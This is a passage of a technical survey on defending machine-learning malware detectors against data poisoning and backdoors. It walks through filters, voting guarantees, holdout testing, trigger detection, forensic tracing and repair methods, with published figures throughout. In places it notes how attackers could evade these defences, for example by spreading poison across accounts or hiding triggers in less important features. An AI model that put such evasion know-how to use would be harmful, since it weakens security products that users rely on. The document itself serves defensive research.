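| Independent | Clustering | 56% | 31% | 44% | 29% |
| Independent | Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 44% | 33% |
| Combined | Isolation forest | 3% | 3% | 17% | 16% |
| Combined | Clustering | 27% | 38% | 17% | 16% |
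| Combined | Spectral signatures | 5% | 15% | 17% | 21% |

The isolation forest removed all the poisoned files that carried the rare trigger, along with a modest number of clean files. With the combined trigger, it did no better than deleting benign files at random, and the other two filters did worse than random deletion.

The isolation forest also worked only because the researchers had limited the features it examined. When it examined all the features, it found about 1% of the poison. It found none in the Android data and 12.5% in the PDF data. An operator therefore has to guess which features the attacker will use. The most important ones are a reasonable guess, but an attacker can choose others.

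### Loss and nearest-neighbour filters

A loss filter discards the files whose labels are least probable according to a model. It ranks files by their loss, which is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the file's label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6.

Rejecting samples with a high loss works only if the model has not already learned from the poison. After training on 100 mislabelled copies of a file, a model may assign the wrong label a high probability, so further copies have a low loss. An operator can reduce this problem by scoring each batch with a model that has not trained on it. But correctly labelled files that the detector misclassifies also have a high loss, and those are often the most useful for training.

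Yang, Wang and colleagues tested a loss filter, spectral signatures and three other filters against Bi-Iocane, removing the most suspicious 5% of each class. They also tested a vote among five models. With labels from 13 antivirus engines, the average attack success rate was 92% without a defence and between 82% and 87% with one. The filters could have done much better, because 5% of the training set was about 8,700 files and only about 6,000 files were poisoned.

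These success rates don't show how much poison the filters removed. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with 50 copies per target and 82% with 25, so a filter could have removed three quarters of the copies and still left the attack about as successful as in these tests. The defences' effect also varied by detector. The loss filter cut the attack's success from 100% to 55% on a detector that turns files into images, but the vote among five models raised it from 87% to 95% on another.

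A nearest-neighbour filter compares a file's label with the labels of the most similar files in the training set. Lan and colleagues tested one against 100 doctored copies of TikTok, using either 3 or 11 neighbours. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the results were:

| Detector | Filter | Recall without an attack | Attack success with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | None | 88.2% | 80% |
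| Boosted trees | 3 neighbours | 85.3% | 30% |
| Boosted trees | 11 neighbours | 72.6% | 0% |
| Random forest (MaMaDroid features) | None | 58.9% | 100% |
| Random forest (MaMaDroid features) | 3 neighbours | 35.3% | 70% |
| Random forest (MaMaDroid features) | 11 neighbours | 12.1% | 0% |
| Neural network | None | 51.9% | 30% |
| Neural network | 3 neighbours | 58.8% | 60% |
| Neural network | 11 neighbours | 57.0% | 80% |

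The filter stopped the attack on the tree-based detectors, but only by discarding so much useful data that recall fell sharply. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded every time against both. Lan and colleagues explain that the copies lie close together and all carry the same false label, so each copy's label matches those of its neighbours.

Limiting near-duplicates first might correct this weakness. A copy needs at least six others among its 11 neighbours to form a majority, so an attacker needs at least seven copies. If the pipeline keeps no more than five, each has at most four others nearby, and genuine benign apps could outvote them. Lan and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would not restore the recall that the filter loses when there is no attack.

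### Spectral signatures

The spectral signature filter looks for a direction in which a group of poisoned samples stands apart from the rest. It subtracts the average $\mu$ from every sample, finds the direction $v$ along which the samples vary the most and gives each sample $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \bigl((x-\mu)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The method then removes the samples with the highest scores. It comes from image recognition, where it works on a neural network's internal representation of the images. Tree-based detectors have no such representation, so the EMBER test applied the method directly to the features.

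The filter assumes that the poison causes more variation than anything else in the class. Suppose ordinary files have a variance of 1 in the direction of the poison, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the files is poisoned and lies $d$ standard deviations away. The variance in that direction becomes

$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$$

With 1% poison at a distance of five standard deviations, the variance in the poison's direction is about 1.25. The filter would find the poison if the variance were 1 in every other direction, but benign software includes games, drivers and installers, which differ greatly. If those differences produce a variance of 4 in another direction, the poison has to lie more than 17 standard deviations away for the filter to find it. With 0.1% poison, it has to lie about 55 away.

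This may explain the poor results on EMBER. The filter removed 15% of the clean benign files by design, but only 16% of the poison with the rare trigger. For the neural network, it also removed about 15% of the poison, yet the combined trigger's success rate fell from 15% to 3%. Deleting files at random would have removed as much poison, so differences between training runs may account for part of that improvement.

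### Clustering the benign files

Clean-label backdoors leave a more specific trace, because all the poisoned files carry a benign label and share a few feature values. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter based on this pattern.

1. A decision tree picks the most important features, 16 for Windows files and four for network traffic.
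2. A clustering program groups the benign files by those features. It can find more than 1,000 groups.
3. The filter assumes that the largest group is clean and trains a model on it, together with all the malicious files.
4. It adds the 5% of groups with the lowest average loss to the training data, trains a new model and repeats.
5. It stops when it has added 80% of the groups, and discards the rest.

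In a refined version, the filter continues past 80% but treats a group as suspicious if training on it reduces its loss by an unusually large amount. A large reduction suggests that the group contains something the model could not learn elsewhere, such as a trigger. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues tested both versions on a tenth of the EMBER data, using the independently chosen triggers:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no filter | Success, 80% cut-off | Success, loss-change test |
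|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 6.4% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

The loss-change test also worked on the combined trigger, which had defeated the earlier filters. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the attack's success rate fell from 49% to 1.5%. On network traffic, the 80% cut-off reduced the main attack's success rate against boosted trees from 51–88% to at most 6.5%. These are the best results of any filter here against clean-label backdoors, although the EMBER figures average only two runs.

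The false positive rate on EMBER was about 2%, too high for many uses. To lose less data, the researchers also tried keeping the suspicious files and replacing their most important feature values with values from accepted files. This lowered the false positive rate to about 1.65% but often made the attack stronger. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack's success rate rose from 59% to 68%.

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a trigger from a mixture of important and unimportant features. The poisoned files would then be less likely to form a group in the features that the filter uses, though the backdoor would probably be weaker. An attacker could also imitate the largest group, which the filter always accepts. Because the filter accepts every file labelled malicious, it offers no protection against harmless programs falsely given that label.

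### Rejecting samples that harm a test model

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) judges a sample by its effect on the trained model rather than by its features. Researchers proposed it in 2008 to defend the spam filter SpamBayes. For each new message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trained the filter with and without the new message, and compared its errors on the test messages. They repeated this five times and rejected the message if adding it caused significantly more errors on average.

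Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) caught every attack message in a test of seven variants of an attack that fills spam with ordinary words, and it wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message made the filter misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, compared with at most 4.4 for each ordinary spam message. The test was small, but this gap made it easy to set a threshold for rejecting messages.

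RONI failed against an attack on one particular future message. It can detect only harm that shows up on the test messages, and those did not include the target. A backdoor should also pass the test, because hardly any ordinary test file contains the trigger.

The method also suits small training sets better than large ones. One file among 169,000 may have no measurable effect, whereas one message is a large part of a set of 21. Testing 100,000 files with five random draws each would require training half a million models with a new file included, plus others for comparison. Testing groups of similar files together would require fewer models and would reveal poison that works only when many poisoned files are added, though the harm would still have to appear on the test files.

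### Letting many models vote

An operator can also limit the influence of the poison that gets through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains a model on each and classifies each input by a vote of the models. A fixed function of each sample's contents determines its part, so adding one sample changes only one part and at most one vote.

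With two classes and an odd number of models, if $n_1$ models vote for the winning verdict and $n_2$ against it, the verdict is certain to survive any

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added files. The brackets mean rounding down. With nine models that judge a malicious file, the guarantee works out as follows:

| Votes, malicious to benign | Added files the verdict survives | Worst case after that many | Worst case after one more |
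|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 4 | 5 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| 7 to 2 | 2 | 5 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| 5 to 4 | 0 | 5 to 4 | 4 to 5 |

This holds regardless of what the added files contain or how they are labelled. Removing a file also counts as one change, and altering an existing file counts as two. The guarantee is only that the verdict will stay the same, not that it is correct.

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, and more models mean less training data for each. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test verdicts against nine added or removed images, with 70% accuracy. With 250 models, the guarantee fell to five images and accuracy to 56%, because each model had too little data. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, 1,200 models guaranteed half of the verdicts against 448 changes, with 96% accuracy.

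To protect a verdict against 100 poisoned files, an operator needs at least 200 models that all agree. Each would train on only about 845 files from the training set that Yang, Wang and colleagues used, but on 50,000 from a training set of ten million. A large vendor could therefore protect against a fixed number of poisoned files much more easily than a small one, but it has no such advantage against a fixed share. To withstand 0.1% poison among ten million files, it would need at least 20,000 models with 500 files each.

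The five-model vote used against Bi-Iocane could guarantee that a verdict would withstand at most two added files. The attack added 100 per target, so the vote's failure is consistent with the theory. Splitting the files by content also spread the copies across all five parts, so each model trained on about 20 of them.

An operator could instead assign files to models by source, such as the publisher or uploading account. All the files from one source would then affect a single vote, and the guarantee would cover a number of poisoned sources instead of a number of poisoned files. Attackers could still open more accounts, but sending more files from one account would not affect more votes. The assignment rule must not depend on which other files arrive, or adding one file could change the training data of several models.

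Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, give up that condition to get parts of equal size. They sort samples by hash and deal them out in turn, so an extra sample can shift others into different parts. Their ensembles of up to 21 random forests take little compute to run, and even the smallest protected against random label flips. This helps against careless mislabelling, but the attacker in these tests chose samples at random, and Levine and Feizi's guarantee probably doesn't apply here.

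According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. The large triggers that Yang, Lie and Papernot used did not meet that condition. They caused even a clean classifier to label nearly all malware as benign, and voting would not correct that error.

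A security product also needs very few false alarms, so an operator with 50 models might flag a file only if at least 45 vote malicious. A harmless file with no malicious votes is then guaranteed to stay unflagged if an attacker adds up to 44 files to the training data, but malware that all 50 models recognise is guaranteed to be caught only if the attacker adds five or fewer. A stricter threshold therefore protects harmless software from false alarms but makes it easier to get malware through.

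Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues consider guaranteed defences impractical for security, because they lower accuracy too much and because malicious samples are often too scarce to divide. Better voting schemes may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample in several models and obtains stronger guarantees, though Severi and colleagues call the improvement modest. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this scheme and the one it improves on are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, if the conjecture is true and the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

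### Why strict filters also reject new malware

Operators retrain a detector so that it learns about files it doesn't yet recognise. Most filters treat these files as suspicious because they are unusual, have a high loss and make trusted models disagree. Uncertainty sampling would send many of the same files to an analyst first. None of the trials above counted how many of the rejected unpoisoned files came from new malware families. The three-model filter rejects 15.5% of unpoisoned files overall, but it may reject a much larger share of those from new families, which matter most for retraining.

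Voting has the same problem, even though it rejects no samples. If 51 models all classify a file as benign, adding 25 files to the training data cannot change the verdict, even if they are genuine, correctly labelled samples of a new malware family. Any defence that stops a small number of poisoned files from changing a verdict, whatever the files contain, also stops the same number of genuine files from changing it.

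The conflict is less severe when the operator knows which kind of attack to expect. A clean-label backdoor needs its poisoned files to be labelled benign, so the filter by Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues can leave every malicious file in training. The detector still learns about new malware, but the filter discards some rare benign programs. Discarding malware with a false benign label also does little harm, since training on it would teach the detector to classify similar malware as benign. The hardest case is an unfamiliar file labelled malicious, which could be the first sample of a new family or a harmless program that someone has doctored.

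Holding suspicious files for a second check wastes less data than deleting them. If the 100,000 files in the base-rate example are a month's intake, the filter sets aside 16,301. Two sandbox machines, each spending five minutes per file, could run them all within the month. Analysts could also label a random 200 of the held files to learn what the filter is setting aside. About 12 of those 200 would be poisoned.

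The sandbox would expose most of the false labels but would also clear every clean-label sample. Before releasing the cleared files, the operator should check whether many of them share the same unusual feature values, and admit only a few from each such group.

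## Testing a retrained model before release and repairing a poisoned one

Some poisoned samples will get past any filter, so an operator also has to test each retrained model before releasing it. The basic tool is a trusted holdout, a set of labelled samples that come from sources the attacker cannot reach and are kept out of training. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 published backdoor defences and called a clean holdout a standard assumption, but in practice the operator has to build one.

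### Building a trusted holdout

Benign test files are easier to secure than malicious ones, because the operator can get them directly from software publishers or its own office machines. Malware always comes from an attacker, so the operator can protect only how the files are chosen and labeled. Files that investigators recovered from infected customers are better than public uploads, because an attacker would have to infect a customer to get each one into the test.

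A holdout set drawn from the training feed, with the same labels, would be no use for detecting poisoning. If antivirus engines label doctored copies of a harmless program as malicious, a model that has learned this false label scores better on that set than a model that hasn't.

Many labels settle after a month or more, but a doctored file may still be mislabeled, so an analyst should also check some files by hand. If the analyst checks 300 randomly chosen files and finds no wrong labels, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong.

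Concept drift makes a holdout stale, because last year's files only show how well a model detects last year's malware. An operator could replace a twelfth of the files each month and move the retired ones into training. Changes in the score would then be partly due to the new files, so the operator should run both the old and new models on the current set. Waiting longer for labels also makes the holdout older, so with an eight-month delay it contains no files from the last eight months.

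The trusted files used to set the decision threshold need to be separate from those used to measure the false positive rate. An operator who uses the same files for both will tend to underestimate that rate.

### What the score can show

Suppose a holdout contains 10,000 malware files and the model detects 95% of them. At 95% confidence, the sampling error of the measured recall is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0043$$

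or about 0.4 percentage points either way. A loss of eight points, such as the one Dolejš and colleagues caused with lightly disguised malware, would be obvious.

The targeted attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues would not show up in a holdout test. It lowered the F1 score by 0.15 points, and even if missed malware caused all of that loss, recall would have fallen by only about 0.3 points. A larger holdout would reduce the sampling error, but retraining also changes scores for reasons unrelated to poisoning. For MalConv2, a network that reads raw bytes, the poisoned models scored higher than the clean one in four of the six attack settings.

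Backdoors are even harder to find by testing on holdout files, because none of those files carries the trigger. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in Android detectors that let through between 83% and 99.9% of the target malware when it carried the trigger. The backdoored detectors classified 98.5% to 98.6% of ordinary apps correctly, compared with 98.5% for a clean detector, so testing on more ordinary apps would not have exposed the backdoors.

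The holdout has to contain many more benign files than malicious ones. A model with a false positive rate of 0.1% should raise about 10 false alarms on 10,000 benign files, but the count could easily fall anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance. On a million benign files, it should raise 1,000, give or take about 60.

### Comparing two models file by file

An average can hide files that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call these negative flips, and call corrections in the other direction positive flips. The change in accuracy is simply

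$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} = \text{positive flip rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

An update that loses 300 malware files and gains 350 therefore looks like an improvement.

Negative flips are common even without an attack. Ghiani and colleagues tested updates on three Android data sets and found that up to 3–6% of previously detected malware got past the new model. In the 10,000-file example, that would be roughly 285 to 570 files, and a few files that an attacker targeted would be hard to pick out among them. The tests used methods that update a model without all its old training data, so full retraining may cause a different number of flips.

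Grouping the flips by malware family or software publisher helps show whether they are concentrated. If 5% of all malware files flip, a family with 50 holdout files should have two or three flips. Forty would justify an investigation, although related files can also flip together after an ordinary update. Records from earlier releases would show how often that happens.

Ghiani and colleagues also roughly halved the number of negative flips by adding a penalty to training:

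$$\lambda\sum_i \bigl[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbb{1}(f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i)\bigr]\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x_i)-f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The last part measures how far the new model's output $f(x_i)$ is from the old model's. The weight $\alpha$ applies to every training file, and $\beta$ applies only to files that the old model classified correctly. The constant $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty.

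Fewer ordinary flips make comparisons more precise. The margin of error on the change in recall is about 0.5 points if 300 malware files flip each way, and about 0.35 if 150 do. However, if the old model already contains a backdoor, any clean-label poison still in the training set counts as correctly classified, so the penalty would push the new model to treat it as the old one did.

### Watch-lists and staged release

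A watch-list is a fixed set of files whose verdicts matter individually, such as operating system components, popular programs and notorious malware. The operator scores them with every new model and investigates each new error, regardless of the model's average accuracy.

A watch-list containing WannaCry and Kaspersky's scanner would have exposed the attacks that Yang, Wang and colleagues aimed at those two programs. But an attacker can choose an obscure target, and defenders can't list a malware author's next program in advance.

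Scoring a list of programs with the retrained model takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into maintaining the list and investigating ordinary errors. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a list of 10,000 benign programs would produce about ten false alarms even without an attack. Comparing these with the old model's errors shows which ones are new.

Staged release tests the model on files that the operator didn't choose. One version gives the new model to a small share of customers first. This should reveal false alarms on popular programs quickly, because even 1% of customers will run most of them. It is much less effective against rare malware. If an attacker's files reach 20 customers a day and 1% of customers have the new model, the files would reach one of those customers only every five days on average.

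The operator can avoid this problem by running both models on all customers' files while acting only on the old model's verdicts. Analysts or a sandbox can then check a sample of the most suspicious disagreements, which are files that the old model flags and the new one passes. The method's detection rate is unknown, because there are no published results for it against poisoning comparable to those for the attacks. It can't expose a backdoor that the old model also contains, or one that the attacker doesn't use during the trial. In case an attacker waits until the trial ends, the operator could keep the old model running in the background for some months after release.

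Testing a retrained model before release takes extra computing and delays protection. If the declines that Chen and colleagues and Saul and colleagues measured were steady, a two-week trial would lower the F1 score by about 0.02 on Android and 0.0025 on Windows.

### Searching the model for a trigger

Some tests look for the backdoor itself. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes a model assign almost any input to the same class. MNTD compares the suspect model with thousands of clean and backdoored ones. Neither worked against the selective backdoors of Yang, Chen and colleagues.

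MNTD did better on the explanation-guided backdoor in EMBER detectors, with an area under the curve of 0.919. However, the attacker had poisoned 4% of the data, and the defender knew which 35 features an attacker could change. The area under the curve fell to 0.800 without a step that tunes the test inputs.

MNTD also takes a lot of computation. Yang, Chen and colleagues trained 4,608 models for it, using 2% of the clean training data. An operator who releases a model every month and accepts a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a clean one will block about one good release a year.

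A defender could search for a selective backdoor one malware family at a time. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that a malware author could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups, each with its own trigger.

In a simpler check, the operator searches the new training data for benign files that share unusual feature values, copies those values into the feature lists of holdout malware, and scores the result with both the old and new models. If the new model classifies far more of this malware as benign than the old one does, the shared values may be a trigger. This check is untested, and it depends on finding the right values.

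The comparison with the old model is essential because some triggers fool clean models too. Nguyen and colleagues found that a clean EMBER detector classified almost 90% of malware carrying their trigger as benign. With such a trigger, a high attack success rate alone is poor evidence that anyone has poisoned the model.

### Testing incoming files for a trigger

Another approach is to keep the suspect model in service and test the files it receives. STRIP combines a file's features with those of many clean files and checks how much the verdict varies. If the file contains a trigger, the verdict should stay the same. Yang, Chen and colleagues tried STRIP on an ordinary backdoor in an Android detector. It missed 33.5% of files with the trigger when it rejected 15% of clean files, and 97% when it rejected 3%. Against the selective backdoors, it missed 88% to 90% even when it rejected 15% of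 clean files.

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to distinguish files with a trigger from files that are merely new. The method overwrites a growing number of a file's most important features and measures how much the model's malware score changes. Overwriting part of a trigger should break the backdoor and change the score sharply, while the score of a new but harmless file should change less.

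They first tested network detectors that turn raw traffic into small images. They poisoned 5% of the benign training samples and left one application out of training to represent drift. They kept eight models on which the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time. These models classified 97.2% to 99.5% of ordinary test traffic correctly, so testing on a holdout set would not have revealed the poisoning.

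With 100 features overwritten, the malware score changed by about 225% for traffic with the trigger, 150% for unfamiliar Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The best threshold was between 140% and 160%. When the unfamiliar traffic came from the Tinba botnet instead of Gmail, it looked much like familiar traffic, but traffic with the trigger still stood out.

DUBIOUS, an earlier detector of triggered inputs tested for comparison, found 96% of poisoned samples among familiar traffic but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly because it rejected harmless traffic. Its error rate rose to 72% on unfamiliar Gmail traffic, so it would be of little use in a retraining loop, where a detector has to cope with drift.

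The Android results are less conclusive. The backdoors succeeded 59% to 73% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary apps stayed above 98%. Scores changed most for apps with the trigger, but they also changed considerably for unfamiliar malware, and Yudin and colleagues give no detection rate. In the traffic test they had overwritten features with values from malicious traffic, but here they used values from benign apps because all the unfamiliar apps were malware. An operator wouldn't know in advance whether to use benign or malicious values.

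The attacks and the traffic defence both used SHAP, the attacks to choose trigger features and the defence to choose which features to overwrite, so an attacker who hides the trigger in less important features might evade the defence. The Android test ran 10,000 altered copies of each app through the model at every noise level, so an operator would probably reserve the method for suspicious files. The method flags inputs but does not repair the model.

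### Tracing a wrong verdict to its source

Repair often starts when a customer or analyst reports a wrong verdict. The operator then needs to find the training files that caused it.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces a wrong verdict back to the poisoned training samples by elimination. The method groups samples that push a neural network's parameters in similar directions, then adjusts the network to approximate what it would have been without one group. If the wrong verdict doesn't change, the method clears that group and continues with the rest. The paper reports a precision of over 98.4% and a recall of 96.8% across the attacks it tested.

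The remaining samples can still matter. If 100 doctored copies caused the error, a recall of 96.8% would leave about three, which is not far below the five per target that were often enough for Yang, Wang and colleagues.

Elimination can also fail when an attacker spreads the poison across accounts. If two accounts each supply enough copies to cause the error, removing either account's files changes nothing, and the method may clear both. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, identify this weakness in methods that remove one contributor at a time. They instead score each training sample by whether it pushed the network towards the wrong verdict. A score of this kind is

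$$s(z)=\sum_t w_t\,\frac{g_t(z)\cdot g_t(\hat z)}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(\hat z)\rVert}$$

Here $z$ is a training sample and $\hat z$ is the misclassified file with its wrong label. At each saved stage $t$ of training, $g_t$ is the direction in which a sample would change the network's settings, and $w_t$ is the weight of that stage. The score is high when both samples would change the settings in the same direction. UTrace combines the scores of each contributor's most relevant samples, so that thousands of harmless files don't dilute the scores of a few poisoned ones. Rose and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on four data sets covering images, text and malware.

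UTrace is meant for organisations that train a model together without showing each other their data. An antivirus vendor has an easier task because it can inspect every file, but it may not know which accounts belong to the same person. Rose and colleagues also note that someone could report a false error to incriminate an innocent contributor.

Before any attack happens, the operator must start recording the exact training files for each release, their sources, their labels at the time and the saved stages of training. UTrace reduces the storage needed by keeping compressed directions for only part of the network. Tree-based detectors such as LightGBM don't have the same kind of adjustable settings, so an operator could instead start with training files that are close to the misclassified file and carry the wrong label. This approach would work better for targeted attacks than for backdoors.

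### Removing the poison or returning to an older model

Once the operator has found the poisoned files, the most thorough repair is to delete them and train a new model from scratch. The operator should also recheck any labels the poisoned model assigned and repeat the test that revealed the problem. A general search for suspicious files is a poor substitute for tracing the poisoned ones, since filtering the training data and retraining did little to stop the attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues.

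Full retraining is also slow and expensive for a large vendor. Ghiani and colleagues consider it impractical when a data set grows to billions of samples. Returning to an earlier model takes far less time, provided the operator has kept one from before the first poisoned file arrived. The cost is lost protection against newer malware. If the declines measured by Chen and colleagues on Android and by Saul and colleagues on Windows were steady, the loss would be roughly this:

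| Age of the model restored | Loss in F1 score, Android | Loss in F1 score, Windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 3 months | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 6 months | 0.23 | 0.03 |

In practice, detectors' performance declines unevenly, and Joyce and colleagues found little loss on Windows files over 12 weeks. Still, restoring a version from a few months earlier is much safer for a Windows detector than for an Android one.

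If an attack targets a few known files, returning to an old model could do more harm than the attack. The operator can keep the new model and correct its verdicts on those files with an allow-list or a signature while preparing a clean replacement. If the problem is that the detection threshold has moved, resetting it using trusted files may be enough.

A backdoor affects files that the operator hasn't seen yet, so a list of known files won't stop it. As a temporary measure, the operator can run an older clean model beside the new one and flag a file if either model does. The older model can catch malware that relies on the backdoor, while the new one still catches recent malware. If each model has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate is at most 0.2%. Running both models doesn't help against poisoning that causes false alarms, or against triggers that also fool a clean model.

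Waiting for ordinary retraining to repair the damage is much less dependable, especially for backdoors.

### Purifying a trained network

An operator who can't retrain from scratch can try to remove a backdoor from the finished model, most obviously by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on clean data. Nguyen and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning left the backdoor in their Android detectors almost intact, and attacks still succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. As with ordinary retraining, clean apps contain little that would train the backdoor out of the model.

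To repair a poisoned network, PBP first looks for the parts that support the backdoor. It trains a fresh network on clean data while making the average and spread of its internal signals match those recorded in the poisoned network, and flags the parameters that this matching pushes hardest. PBP then adds random noise to the poisoned network and fine-tunes it on clean data. In alternate rounds, it reverses the updates to the flagged parameters to move them away from what they had learned.

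These are the results for Android detectors with a backdoor that protected one malware family. The last column shows the effect of 20 further rounds of ordinary training on the same clean data:

| Poisoning rate | Measure | Before repair | After PBP | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Attack success | 82.9% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| 0.5% | Accuracy | 98.5% | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| 1% | Attack success | 99.9% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
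| 1% | Accuracy | 98.5% | 96.9% | 97.7% |
| 2% | Attack success | 99.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 2% | Accuracy | 98.6% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| 5% | Attack success | 99.7% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 5% | Accuracy | 98.6% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

PBP removed most of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to benign apps that the repaired detector flags as malware. About 90% of the apps were benign, so this loss means the false positive rate rose by about two points. At that rate, a vendor whose customers open a million harmless new files a day would get 20,000 extra false alarms a day. Further training recovers some of the accuracy, though probably not enough for a commercial product.

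On Windows files, PBP reduced the attack success rate from about 99% to between 15% and 18% and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues say ordinary fine-tuning methods failed on these files because they left the rate above 99%. But the clean detector also passed almost 90% of malware with this trigger, so even perfect removal of the backdoor would have left a very high rate. The Android results are better evidence of repair, because the clean detector there passed only 0.01% of the target malware with the trigger.

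PBP worked on the Android backdoor even with fewer than 1,000 clean samples. Those samples must be trustworthy, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of poisoned ones to future work. The operator also needs separate files to test the repair. PBP relies on internal layers that tree-based detectors don't have, so it can't repair a LightGBM model.

Abad and colleagues give further reasons to be careful with published repairs. Of the 183 defences they reviewed, 73% had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image sets. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running time.

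Abad and colleagues then ran more than a dozen defences themselves, using default settings. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, several defences damaged models that had no backdoor. Accuracy after the defence ranged from 82% to less than 4%. Metasift, the only defence that worked well on the much larger ImageNet, left clean CIFAR-100 models with 13% accuracy. Three other methods sometimes failed to finish within ten hours.

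These experiments covered only images, and better settings might have improved some results, so they don't show that PBP would fail on another malware detector. An operator should still try any repair on a clean model first to see how much it lowers accuracy.
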